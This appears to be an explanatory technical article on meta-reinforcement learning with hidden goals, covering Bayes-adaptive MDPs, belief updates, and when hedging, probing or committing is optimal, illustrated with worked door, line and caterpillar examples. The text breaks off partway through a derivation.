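# Do agents trained across many hidden goals learn to hedge and to probe before committing?

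## Background: training an agent on many goals without telling it which one applies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent observes its situation and acts, a reward function scores the outcome with a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-reward actions more likely. In the textbook case, one reward function, and so one goal, applies throughout training. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) instead uses a distribution of goals. The aim is to produce an agent that does well on any goal from that distribution, including goals absent from its training, after only a little experience with each.

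In much of this work, the agent has to infer its current goal from its observations and rewards, and taking longer usually lowers its score. Uncertainty about the goal gives the agent reasons to act in ways that would be pointless if it knew its one goal. It can hedge by holding a position from which several goals remain reachable, and probe by taking an action for what the outcome will reveal. It can also delay committing, which means taking a step that serves one goal but makes the others hard or impossible to reach. Researchers have studied whether training produces such behavior using mathematics that dates back to the 1950s and experiments, most of them from 2016 or later.

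### One goal: the Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent with a single goal is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, a robot might be at a hub surrounded by five cells, one of which holds a prize. Each cell is one move from the hub and connects to the others only through it. The *state* is the robot's current location, so there are six states. The *actions* are to move or to stay put. The *reward* is 1 for reaching the prize, which also ends the episode, and each move subtracts 0.3. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which reward counts, here long enough to visit every cell. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

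In symbols, an MDP is a tuple

$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, T_0, R, \gamma, H),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $T_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $R$ is the reward function and $H$ the horizon. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return,

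$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}\right].$$

With the prize in cell 3 and no discounting, the best policy is to walk to cell 3, for a return of 0.7. A different prize cell means a different reward function and therefore a different MDP. $R_g$ is the reward function when the goal is $g$, and $p(g)$ is the goal distribution, which here gives each of the five cells probability 1/5. Tasks in meta-RL can also differ in dynamics and starting states, as Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. In the hidden-goal case, only the reward function varies.

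### Goal given and goal hidden

There are two quite different ways to train one agent on all five prize positions. The first is to supply the goal as an input, so that the policy has the form $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. Such an agent may train on a million goals and still never face uncertainty about any of them. Once $g$ arrives it is in an ordinary MDP, and if it does badly, the reason is poor training and not missing information about the goal. (A camera image that shows the prize has the same effect as an explicit label.)

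The second way is to withhold $g$. Now the robot at the hub has five candidate reward functions and one body, and it must choose its first move before it has any evidence. Its policy needs memory, because the right action depends on the history

$$h_t = (s_0, a_0, r_1, s_1, \ldots, s_t)$$

and not just on the current state. The hub looks the same before and after a visit to an empty cell, but going back to that cell would be a waste of 0.3.

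Beck and colleagues describe this second case as a partially observable MDP, a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe part of the state. Here, the hidden part is the identity of the task. They point out that the agent's observations have to include its past rewards, which other partially observable problems generally leave out. Because the reward function is unknown, rewards give the agent evidence about the task as well as measuring its performance.

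An agent that is told the goal at the start can do at least as well on average as one that is not, because it can ignore the information. The average performance of the best policy for an agent that knows the goal, called the informed policy, is therefore an upper bound on what an agent can achieve when the goal is hidden.

### The meta-training loop

Two groups published nearly the same method in November 2016. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its usual name, short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The other paper was *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). Both use a recurrent neural network, which passes a vector of numbers (its hidden state, or memory) from each step to the next.

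1. The training program draws a goal from the goal distribution, does not show it to the network, and clears the network's memory.
2. The network acts for one or more episodes. Each episode begins afresh from a starting state, but the goal stays the same. Duan and colleagues call the whole run of episodes with one goal a *trial*.
3. At each step the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag for whether the episode has just ended. Its memory persists across episodes within the trial.
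4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the total reward over the whole trial.
5. The program draws a new goal, clears the memory, and starts again.

(The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who reads the originals. What Duan and colleagues call a trial is an "episode" for Wang and colleagues, who use "trial" for a single choice within it.)

Wang and colleagues checked how much the reward input matters. Their simplest test was a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay out with different unknown probabilities. The network trained on 20,000 such machines, with 100 pulls on each. When the researchers removed only the previous reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance, as one would expect. The reward still drove the weight updates during training, but without it as an input the network could not tell which lever paid out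 more often on the current machine.

Step 4 is where the design differs most from ordinary training. With $N$ episodes of $H$ steps in a trial, the horizon becomes $H^+ = N \times H$, and training looks for network weights $\theta$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{g \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\, g}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}\right].$$

The goal $g$ appears in the expectation, but the policy does not receive it as an input. Because the sum runs over the trial instead of the episode, an early loss can be worthwhile if it leads to later gains. In Duan and colleagues' maze task, the maze and the target stay fixed for several episodes, so the best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the rest.

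Some experiments leave part of the reward out of the training objective. Beck and colleagues write the objective with a number $K$ of opening episodes whose returns are not counted. If $K$ is zero, exploration has to gain at least as much reward as it loses, counting from the first step. A positive $K$ lets the agent take risks in those first episodes without lowering its score, so training will favor different exploration. Two agents with the same goals and the same network can therefore learn to behave differently because they were trained with different values of $K$.

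RL² is still the usual starting point. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) treat it as the first landmark among agents that adapt through memory, in a line of work leading to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also presents it as a prominent example of the approach.

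### Why the adaptation happens in memory

The agent learns in two ways in this loop. Its weights change slowly, over thousands of trials, and come to reflect what the goals have in common. Its memory changes at every step and reflects what has happened since the current goal was drawn. Weight updates can't adapt the agent to the current goal, because that goal is replaced long before the training algorithm has averaged over many trials.

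The clearest demonstration that the network adapts through its memory comes from Wang and colleagues. After training, they stopped weight updates by setting the learning rate to zero, then ran the network on 300 new bandit problems. It still adapted to each one, and because the weights were fixed, only its memory can account for that. The same network takes different actions in the same place when its memory holds a different record.

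Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, treat the trained network as a machine that moves from one memory state to another as inputs arrive. To act or predict well, it only needs to store a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the future. For a coin of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails so far are enough, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should lead to the same memory state.

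Ortega and colleagues tested this by training a small recurrent network of 20 units to predict coin tosses in sequences of ten. Plotted in two dimensions, the network's memory states formed a lattice that closely resembled the one theory predicts for the counts of heads and tails. This was a very simple prediction task, though, with no actions to choose. They also caution that training does not guarantee that the network finds the most compact summary, and that runs from different random starting points can produce different internal mechanisms.

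### Belief and Bayes' rule

For a hidden goal, the natural summary of the evidence is the belief: the probability that the evidence so far gives to each possible goal. The word implies nothing about a mind. A belief $b_t$ is a list of numbers that add up to 1, and it starts out equal to the goal distribution, $b_0(g) = p(g)$. Bayes' rule gives the next list after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and observes an outcome $o$:

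$$b_{t+1}(g) = \frac{P(o \mid g, s, a)\, b_t(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(o \mid g', s, a)\, b_t(g')}.$$

In words, multiply each goal's probability by how likely that goal made the outcome, then rescale so that the total is 1 again.

Suppose the robot visits cell 1 and finds it empty. This observation has probability 0 if the prize is in cell 1 and probability 1 if it is in any other cell. Cell 1's probability therefore drops to 0, while the other four cells keep their 1/5 each, for a total of 4/5. Dividing by that total raises each of the four to 1/4. A second empty cell raises the remaining three to 1/3 each, and a third raises the remaining two to 1/2 each. After a fourth, the robot can be certain that the prize is in the one cell it hasn't visited.

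The evidence can also be noisy. Suppose a visit to the prize cell reveals the prize only four times in five. One empty visit to cell 1 then lowers that cell's probability to 1/21, about 0.05, and raises each of the others to 5/21, about 0.24. The goal distribution matters too. Suppose visits are reliable, but the prize was in cell 1 in 60% of training trials and in each other cell in 10%. An empty visit to cell 1 would then raise each of the others from 0.10 to 0.25. An agent's calibration is limited by how closely the goals it meets match the goals it trained on.

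### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

Adding the agent's belief about the goal to the state removes the hidden part of the problem. A robot at the hub with an unknown goal is then in the combined state "at the hub, with this belief", and the agent has access to both parts. The decision problem over these combined states, or *hyper-states*, is an ordinary MDP called the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP).

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, a method for training networks with an explicit approximate belief, give the general form, in which both rewards and dynamics may be unknown. When only the goal is hidden it simplifies. The reward for an action is its expected reward under the current belief,

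$$R^+(s, b, a) = \sum_g b(g)\, R_g(s, a),$$

and each transition changes two things at once, the physical state through $T$ and the belief through Bayes' rule. Let $V_k(s, b)$ be the highest expected return attainable with $k$ steps left, and let $V_0 = 0$. Then

$$V_k(s, b) = \max_a \left\{ R^+(s, b, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k-1}(s', b')\big] \right\},$$

where the expectation covers everything the agent might observe next, weighted by its current belief. A policy that always takes a maximizing action is *Bayes-optimal*. Equivalently, it has the highest expected return over the goal distribution among all policies that do not receive the goal.

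The equation has no term that rewards gathering information for its own sake. Information affects an action's value only through $b'$. An action that makes the belief more certain is worth more if and only if that certainty allows better actions in the remaining steps. Zintgraf and colleagues write that the Bayes-optimal policy explores "only insofar as" doing so raises the expected return within the horizon.

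The robot shows how much that last condition matters. If it searches the cells one by one, it finds the prize after 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 moves, an average of 5, because it has to return to the hub after each wrong cell. Each move subtracts 0.3 from the return, so a full search has an expected return of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Stopping partway also has a negative expected return, since even the first visit subtracts 0.3 for a one-in-five chance at the prize. With a single episode, the Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to stay at the hub and collect nothing, although a robot that knew where the prize was would earn 0.7.

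If the prize stays in place for a second episode, the search still loses 0.5 on average, but the robot can then walk straight to the prize for 0.7. The total of 0.2 beats staying put. The goals, penalties and initial belief are the same as before, but the longer horizon makes a search that was not worthwhile the best available policy.

### Where the idea comes from

The construction is much older than deep learning. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, a RAND paper revised in February 1959, Bellman and Kalaba defined the state as a physical point paired with an "information pattern" that Bayes' rule updates. In their worked example, the pattern reduces to the counts of ones and zeros so far, as in the coin-tossing network sixty years later. They traced earlier uses of the technique to a 1956 paper by Bellman on the design of experiments.

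Research on adaptive control considered hidden goals from the start. Bellman and Kalaba listed ignorance of a process's overall purpose among the difficulties a decision-maker may face, and Kalaba studied control when the controller only partially knows the objective in *Some aspects of adaptive control processes* (1959). J. J. Martin's book *Bayesian decision problems and Markov chains* (1967) developed the Bayesian treatment of MDPs. The name "Bayes-adaptive" comes from Michael Duff's dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002).

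### Why exact solutions are rare

The equation for $V_k$ defines the best behavior, but a network is still useful because there can be too many hyper-states to solve the equation directly. In the robot's case, a belief amounts to the set of cells that could still hold the prize. Five cells allow 31 such sets, and thirty cells allow more than a billion. Symmetry sometimes reduces the number of cases, as when the cells surround a hub and only the number left matters. But in a maze or on a map, every set of unvisited places poses a different routing problem.

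Unknown dynamics make planning even harder. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, count up to $|\mathcal{S}|^t$ reachable hyper-states $t$ steps ahead, which is ten billion for ten states and ten steps. Bellman called this growth "the problem of the expanding grid", as Duff and Barto note in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*. Zintgraf and colleagues add that, before planning begins, the designer often does not know the form of the unknown reward function, and computing the belief may be intractable.

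One approximate planner, the tree-search method in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), provably converges to the Bayes-optimal solution, but it has to search anew as it acts. Meta-training moves this computation to the training phase, after which each action takes one pass through the network, but it lacks the guarantee of convergence.

Bandits are the main exception. They have no physical state, and when the arms are independent, the Gittins index reduces the discounted, infinite-horizon problem to a separate calculation for each arm. Short problems can also be solved by brute force. In Duff and Barto's example, an agent divides twenty flips between two biased coins to get as many heads as possible. The counts of heads and tails for both coins have only 10,626 possible combinations, so a computer can work out which coin to flip next in each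 case.

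## What hedging, probing and committing are, and when each is optimal

A hidden-goal problem with two goals and a few moves is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose an agent faces two doors, A and B. A reward of 1 is behind one of them, with equal odds, and the agent does not know which. It can go through a door, look for evidence or stay where it is. The best choice depends more on what the agent can still find out and what it would lose by choosing the wrong door than on how uncertain it is.

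### Definitions

*Committing* to one goal at the expense of the others is a matter of degree. An agent is fully committed once it goes through a door that locks behind it, but if the door stays unlocked, it is committed only to the extent that walking back takes time.

*Probing* and *hedging* are both useful because of evidence that arrives later. An agent probes to get that evidence and hedges so that it can still act on it.

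We can define hedging and probing without referring to the agent's motive by solving the problem twice, first as it stands and then with all later evidence about the goal removed. If an action is best only in the original problem, its advantage comes from that evidence. The action is a probe if it helps produce the evidence, and a hedge if the evidence would have arrived anyway.

### Two doors

Suppose that each door locks behind the agent. A sign on the wall shows which door is right, and reading it reduces the reward by $c$. An agent that picks a door without reading the sign earns 0.5 on average. An agent that reads it first earns $1 - c$, so reading is best whenever $c$ is below 0.5.

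That limit depends on the agent's belief. If the agent already gives door A a probability of 0.9, going through A earns 0.9 on average, so even a perfect sign is worth reading only if reading it reduces the reward by less than 0.1. An unreliable sign may be worth nothing. If a sign that is right four times in five points to B, Bayes' rule lowers A's probability from 0.9 to about 0.69, and A is still the better door. The agent would choose A whatever the sign showed, so it should not give up any reward to read it.

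At even odds, one look at the same unreliable sign is worth up to 0.3, because it raises the chance of finding the right door from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose the agent can look repeatedly, with a fresh chance of error each time. A second look that agrees with the first doesn't change the agent's choice, and one that disagrees makes the odds even again, so switching doors doesn't help. A second look is therefore useless if it is the last one. But if looks are unlimited and each subtracts 0.05 from the return, the best policy is to keep looking until one door is two readings ahead. This gives an expected return of about 0.79, against 0.75 for stopping after one look. The second look helps only because the agent can look again after a disagreement, so a planner that considers one look at a time would miss its value.

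In the next case there is no sign, but an announcement reveals the right door after two steps. Each step of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1, so an agent that waits gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for going at once. This is hedging and not probing, since the announcement comes at the same moment whatever the agent does. Waiting only keeps the agent able to use it. Waiting is better than guessing when the announcement is up to four steps away, and the two tie at five.

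If no announcement ever comes, an agent that waits two steps and then guesses earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. It is as uncertain as before and has as many doors within reach, but neither is a reason to wait. Uncertainty about the goal justifies hedging only if the agent will learn something in time to use it.

Some planning methods get this case wrong. One is QMDP, a common approximation that treats all uncertainty about the hidden state as gone after a single step (*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, 2014). *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) applies QMDP to a problem very close to the silent doors, in which an agent must guess which of two equally likely states it is in and waiting reveals nothing. (In this version the state sometimes flips during the wait, and the only penalty for waiting is a discount factor $\gamma$ of at least 0.9.) The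 best the agent can do is guess at once, for an expected reward of 0.5. QMDP values waiting at $\gamma$, because it treats the state as known after one step. An agent that chose by this value would wait forever, because the odds would still be even after every wait.

Finally, suppose the doors do not lock. After a wrong first choice, the agent can go back and try the other door, with a penalty of $d$. It finds the reward at once half the time and takes the penalty the other half, for an average of $1 - d/2$. (This holds for $d$ below 1. Above that, the penalty exceeds the reward, so the agent should stop after one door, and it averages 0.5.) Trying a door is now also a probe, since an empty room reveals where the reward is. A sign is worth reading only if the penalty for reading it is less than $d/2$.

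*Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2020) uses a task with both kinds of evidence. A simulated robot faces four doors, each open or closed with probability 0.5. It can use a noisy sensor that is far more accurate close up, or crash into a door, which carries a larger penalty but shows for certain whether that door is open. The trained agent, which receives an explicit belief as input, ran to the wall, sensed once or twice, and went through the nearest open door. When the researchers added a large bonus for any change in belief, the agent crashed into doors more often, because a crash changes the belief a great deal, even though the change was not worth the penalty.

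### Hedging by position

The agent at the doors hedges by staying still, but in other problems an agent has to move to a good position to hedge. For example, an agent starts at −2 on a line with two equally likely goals at −4 and +4. It can move one unit per step or stay, and it is told the true goal at step 2. By then it could have reached −4, stayed at −2 or moved to the middle.

| Position at step 2 | Possible arrival steps | Arrives by step 6 | Average arrival step | Average reward with a 0.9 discount |
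|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2 or 10 | half the time | 6 | 0.58 |
| −2 | 4 or 8 | half the time | 6 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 6 or 6 | always | 6 | 0.53 |

With a deadline at step 6, the middle is best because the agent can reach either goal from there exactly on time. An agent that heads for −4 succeeds only if −4 is the goal.

If there is no deadline and every step until arrival carries a fixed penalty, moving to the middle loses its advantage and only ties with heading for −4. This is because the distances to the two goals add up to 8 from anywhere between them, so the average remaining distance is always 4. If the penalty applies only to moves, the two strategies still tie at an average of six moves each, but staying at −2 beats both with an average of four.

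Discounting even reverses the ranking. If the reward shrinks by a tenth with each step, arriving at step 2 instead of step 6 gains more than arriving at step 10 instead of step 6 loses, so gambling on one side beats the middle. The middle gives the smallest spread of arrival times, which is useful under a deadline, where a late arrival loses everything and an early one gains nothing extra.

Unequal odds matter more in some versions than in others. If −4 has a probability of 0.6, heading there brings the average arrival forward to step 5.2, so under a fixed penalty per step the agent should no longer treat the positions as equal. Under the deadline it should still go to the middle unless one goal is certain. An experimenter testing whether an agent hedges therefore has to check that the reward makes hedging worthwhile, because on the same line with the same goals, the agent should go to the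 middle in one version and away from it in another.

### When no evidence can arrive

The silent doors are an instance of a general result. If nothing the agent can observe bears on the goal, the best policy is the one that is best for the average reward function,

$$\bar{R}(s, a) = \sum_g p(g)\, R_g(s, a).$$

The proof takes one line of algebra. The policy $\pi$ does not receive the goal, the transitions do not depend on it, and by assumption neither does anything the agent observes before its last decision. The agent's states and actions therefore have the same probabilities under every goal, which allows the sum over goals to move inside the expectation:

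$$\sum_g p(g)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_g(s_t, a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar{R}(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the expected return in an ordinary MDP with the single reward function $\bar{R}$, so any policy that is optimal in that MDP is also optimal for the hidden-goal problem. In the door example, $\bar{R}$ gives 0.5 for either door and −0.1 for each step of waiting, so the agent should go through a door immediately.

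Training on a million goals in this setting favors the same behavior as training on one suitably chosen reward function, so a large and varied goal distribution does not by itself give an agent a reason to hedge or probe. This holds only if the agent learns nothing about its goal while it still has decisions to make. That is a strong condition, because an agent that sees its rewards during that time will usually learn something about the goal from them. The silent doors meet it only because the reward arrives after the last decision.

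The policy that maximizes average reward can still look cautious. Suppose a third door pays 0.6 whichever goal applies. The agent should take it for its average reward, although an agent that knew the goal never would. This is a compromise, not a hedge, because the agent does not keep the other doors within reach and its choice would be just as good if it never learned anything more about the goal.

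Averaging rewards also differs from averaging actions. In several tasks, Lee and colleagues start with a set of "clairvoyant" experts, each of which assumes a particular hidden situation and outputs the best action for it. They then average these actions, weighted by the belief in each situation. If one expert steers left to a door and another steers right, the average action may lead straight into the wall between them. Maximizing the average reward would not lead there, because the wall gives no reward under either goal.

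### Three values of the same situation

How much an agent can earn from a state $s$ with a belief $b$ depends on what it will learn from then on. Let $V_g^\pi(s)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the goal is $g$, and $V^*(s, b)$ the Bayes-optimal value. Then

$$\max_\pi \sum_g b(g)\, V_g^\pi(s) \;\le\; V^*(s, b) \;\le\; \sum_g b(g)\, \max_\pi V_g^\pi(s).$$

On the left, the agent learns nothing more about the goal, so it picks one policy for all goals, based only on location and time. The left side is therefore the average-reward value with the current belief in place of $p$. On the right, the agent learns the goal at once and can use a different policy for each goal.

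Both inequalities follow from the fact that an agent can always ignore information. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves similar bounds for partially observable problems in general by exchanging the order of the maximum and the sum. (In its lower bound the agent observes nothing whatever, including its own location.)

For the doors, with a sign that costs 0.1 or a return trip that costs 0.2, the values are:

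| Version | Never learns | Bayes-optimal | Told at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking doors, sign | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Locking doors, announcement after two steps | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Locking doors, no evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Doors that do not lock | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the last row, an agent that never learns whether the first room is empty has to visit both rooms to be sure of the reward, so it always makes the return trip. An agent that notices makes the trip only half the time.

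The difference between the first two columns measures what future evidence is worth to an agent that uses it well. It is zero when no evidence can come, because neither hedging nor probing can help then. The difference between the last two columns measures how much even the best possible policy loses through ignorance, in fees, delays and mistakes. This loss is largest with the silent doors, at 0.5, and the agent can't reduce it. A large shortfall from the informed policy therefore doesn't prove that an agent explores badly.

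Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give an example with a longer horizon. A caterpillar hatches on a weed that yields 21 units of reward each time it eats. A nearby bush yields either 150 every time, with probability 0.1, or nothing, and each trip between the plants subtracts 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 420. Going to the bush and staying there whatever it yields is worth only 280, so a caterpillar that could not learn should stay on the weed. One that can learn should check the bush and return if it is bare. This is worth an expected 600, so being able to learn adds 180. If the caterpillar knew from the start what the bush yielded, the same numbers give an average of 662.5, so having to go and look lowers the expected value by 62.5.

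Lidayan and colleagues use the example to criticize what they call certainty-equivalent agents. Such an agent updates its belief correctly after each observation, but it chooses each action as if that belief would never change again, in effect solving the average-reward problem anew at every step. A certainty-equivalent caterpillar compares 420 with 280 and stays on the weed, so it never gets the observation that would have changed its plan. To probe, an agent must not only use the evidence it gets but also consider the value of evidence it does not have yet when choosing actions.

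QMDP, the approximation that waits forever at the silent doors, gives a value between the Bayes-optimal value and the value of being told the goal at once. A QMDP agent expects to learn the goal on the next step whatever it does, so it has no reason to accept an extra penalty to read a sign. *Value-Function Approximations* notes that some QMDP agents never take investigative actions but that others do. For example, at the doors, a QMDP agent reads the sign if that carries a smaller penalty than waiting, because it expects to know the goal afterwards either way.

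### Value of information and value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues also split the Bayes-optimal value in another way, in order to classify the extra rewards that designers sometimes add to guide exploration. Let $h_t$ be the agent's history and $h_0$ its history at the start, before it has learned anything. The *value of opportunity* is what the agent's present physical state would be worth under its initial belief. The *value of information* is the rest:

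$$V^*(s_t, h_t) = \underbrace{V^*(s_t, h_t) - V^*(s_t, h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s_t, h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

Suppose the agent, still in front of the doors, has just read a perfect sign, which reduced its reward by 0.1. It can now expect a further reward of 1. An uninformed agent in the same place could expect 0.9, because it could read the sign too. The value of opportunity is therefore 0.9, and the value of information is 0.1, which equals the penalty for reading the sign. If the penalty were more than 0.5, an uninformed agent would guess instead of reading, and the information would be worth 0.5.

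This value of information concerns evidence the agent already has, while the gap between never learning and learning optimally concerns evidence still to come. It can also be negative, because it compares the agent's prospects after an observation with its prospects before. When the caterpillar is at the bush but hasn't looked, its situation is worth about 637. If the bush turns out to be bare, the situation is worth 394, so the information has a value of −243. The caterpillar is still better off having the information, since otherwise it might stay and starve. Averaged over what the agent might observe, the value of information is never negative.

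Hedging raises the value of opportunity. On the line with a deadline, just before the announcement, the middle has a value of opportunity of 1, compared with 0.5 for −2 or −4. But many other things raise it too. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a goal whose location varies from task to task but is visible from the start. Each step towards it raises the value of opportunity, even though the step reveals nothing and may take the agent further from every other location. Likewise, a state far from an icy cliff edge has a higher value of opportunity than one beside it, whatever the goal.

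A high value of opportunity is thus compatible with full commitment to a single known goal. To identify a hedge, one has to look at the goals separately and check that the position keeps several of them attainable. (Measures of power or empowerment, which score a state by what an agent could do or bring about from it, call for a similar check.)

### Why posterior sampling never reads the sign

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is a popular shortcut for acting under uncertainty. The agent draws one goal at random from its belief and follows the informed policy for that goal. It periodically updates its belief and draws again, often after each episode. For each draw, the agent only has to solve an ordinary MDP, which is far easier than planning over beliefs.

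At the locking doors, a posterior-sampling agent draws A or B and walks through that door. It never reads the sign, even if the penalty $c$ for reading is almost zero, because it acts as if it already knew where the reward was. It earns 0.5, while the Bayes-optimal policy earns $1 - c$. It also does not wait for the announcement, for the same reason, and earns 0.5 instead of 0.8. When no evidence is available, 0.5 is the best possible. Posterior sampling is also optimal when the doors do not lock, because the agent can try one door and then the other if necessary.

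According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), the method suits problems where the best way to learn is to test the most promising actions. The tutorial's counterexample has $k$ actions, one of which is the best, and an extra action that never earns the maximum reward but provides information about the others. Thompson sampling never chooses the extra action, so it rules out the others one at a time. When $k = 100$, it fails 49.5 times on average before finding the best action, whereas using a fully revealing extra action once would identify it.

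Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* that an agent that explores by guessing the task and following the policy for it cannot explore differently from how it exploits. In *Knowledge Is Reward*, Ambrogioni (2021) lists everyday actions that such an agent cannot take, such as asking a question or consulting a map. More training does not help, because the policies the agent samples from do not include these actions.

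Posterior sampling can be inefficient even when there is no sign to read. Zintgraf and colleagues compare strategies for finding a goal hidden in a known region of a grid. The Bayes-optimal strategy searches the possible cells in an efficient order. Posterior sampling picks a cell, takes the shortest route there, then picks another that may be on the far side, so it can recross cells it has already visited. With 15 steps per episode, the Bayes-optimal agent matches the informed policy from the second episode onward, while posterior sampling needs six episodes.

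Posterior sampling can also fail by searching when it would be better to stay put. When the robot at the hub has only one episode, staying put is optimal, but every informed policy goes to fetch the prize. A posterior-sampling robot therefore heads for some cell, keeps searching each time it doesn't find the prize, and averages −0.5 instead of 0.

Ambrogioni uses an even simpler relative of posterior sampling as a lower bound on the Bayes-optimal value. The agent draws a goal once and acts on it for the rest of the episode. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at the locking doors, this agent chooses the likelier door 90% of the time, so it is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Always choosing the likelier door would be right with probability 0.9. Sampling a goal is therefore worse than acting on the average reward when there is nothing to learn.

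### A test: actions that no informed policy takes

Posterior sampling's limitation suggests a way to test whether a trained agent does more than guess a goal and pursue it. At each point, we can work out what an agent that knew the goal would do, for every goal the evidence still allows. If the trained agent consistently does something that none of these informed agents would do, such as reading the sign or waiting at the doors, its behavior depends on its whole belief about the goal rather than on a single guess.

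In two of Lee and colleagues' mazes, one of four or ten possible goals is active. The agent earns a large reward for reaching it and a severe penalty for reaching any other. The agent can also sense, which lowers its reward but gives a noisy measurement of the distance to the active goal. The clairvoyant experts never sense, because each acts as if the goal were already known. To make the panel of experts a fairer baseline, the researchers made it sense at random half the time. Their trained agent, which learned corrections to the panel's advice, sensed mainly near the start and where several possible goals lay close together. No expert recommends sensing, so this behavior must come from what the agent learned about acting under uncertainty.

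The test misses hedges and probes that an agent might also choose if it knew the goal. On the line, an agent that knew the goal was +4 would also move from −2 to the middle. A caterpillar that knew the bush was rich would also check it, and trying an unlocked door is right for one of the two goals. In such cases, how often an agent takes the action is more informative than a single choice. Under the deadline, a Bayes-optimal agent moves to the middle every time, while a posterior sampler does so only when it draws +4, which happens half the time. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar always checks the bush, while a posterior-sampling one sets out for it on only a tenth of its draws.

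An action that no informed policy would take is not always a hedge or a probe. Two examples are taking the door that pays 0.6 whatever the goal is, and staying at the hub. A badly trained agent may also take such an action by mistake.

Training a second agent without the evidence, using a blank sign or no announcement, helps to tell these apart. If reading and waiting were worthwhile only for the evidence, a well-trained agent should do neither, but it should still choose a compromise such as the 0.6 door. Varying the penalty for reading gives a more exact check. With a perfect sign and even odds, the Bayes-optimal agent reads when the penalty is 0.4 and guesses when it is 0.6. An agent that reads in both cases has acquired a habit of gathering information, and one that guesses in both has failed to learn what the sign is worth.

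## The argument that training across goals produces Bayes-optimal behavior

The meta-training loop contains no instruction to compute a belief, read a sign or keep two doors within reach. It draws goals, adds up rewards and adjusts weights. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network that does as well as possible in this loop will nevertheless act as a Bayes-optimal agent would. Their argument needs five premises:

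1. The average return over sampled goals estimates the expected return under the goal distribution.
2. The policy with memory that maximizes this expected return is Bayes-optimal.
3. Training brings the network close to that maximum.
4. The network can store what the best policy needs.
5. The agent is later used on goals and situations like those in training.

Premises 1 and 2 are mathematics. Premises 3 to 5 are empirical, and may hold for one agent and fail for another.

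### From average reward to the best policy

Each trial draws a goal from $p(g)$, and the network's actions lead to some total return $G$. Over $N$ trials with the same weights, the average return is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G^{(n)} \;\approx\; \sum_g p(g)\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi, g}[G] = J(\pi).$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces an exact sum over goals with an average over random draws. It is correct on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of $N$. For example, an agent that guesses at the locking doors gets 0 or 1 each time, so its average over 100 trials is typically off by 0.05. When the penalty for reading is 0.45, the advantage of reading a perfect sign over guessing is also only 0.05, so detecting it reliably in training takes far more trials.

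A network with memory is a policy that does not receive the goal, so if its $J(\pi)$ is the highest possible for such a policy, it is Bayes-optimal by definition. This does not explain how a network that is never given probabilities could learn to act on the right ones.

### How outcomes take the place of Bayes' rule

The answer lies in how often each goal accompanies each history in the training data. Let $o_{k+1}$ be the reward and state that follow action $a_k$. When the goal is $g$, the probability of the history $h_t$ is

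$$P_\pi(h_t \mid g) = T_0(s_0) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(o_{k+1} \mid g, s_k, a_k).$$

Among all the trials that produce this history, the fraction with goal $g$ is therefore

$$P(g \mid h_t) = \frac{p(g)\, P_\pi(h_t \mid g)}{\sum_{g'} p(g')\, P_\pi(h_t \mid g')} = \frac{p(g) \prod_k P(o_{k+1} \mid g, s_k, a_k)}{\sum_{g'} p(g') \prod_k P(o_{k+1} \mid g', s_k, a_k)} = b_t(g).$$

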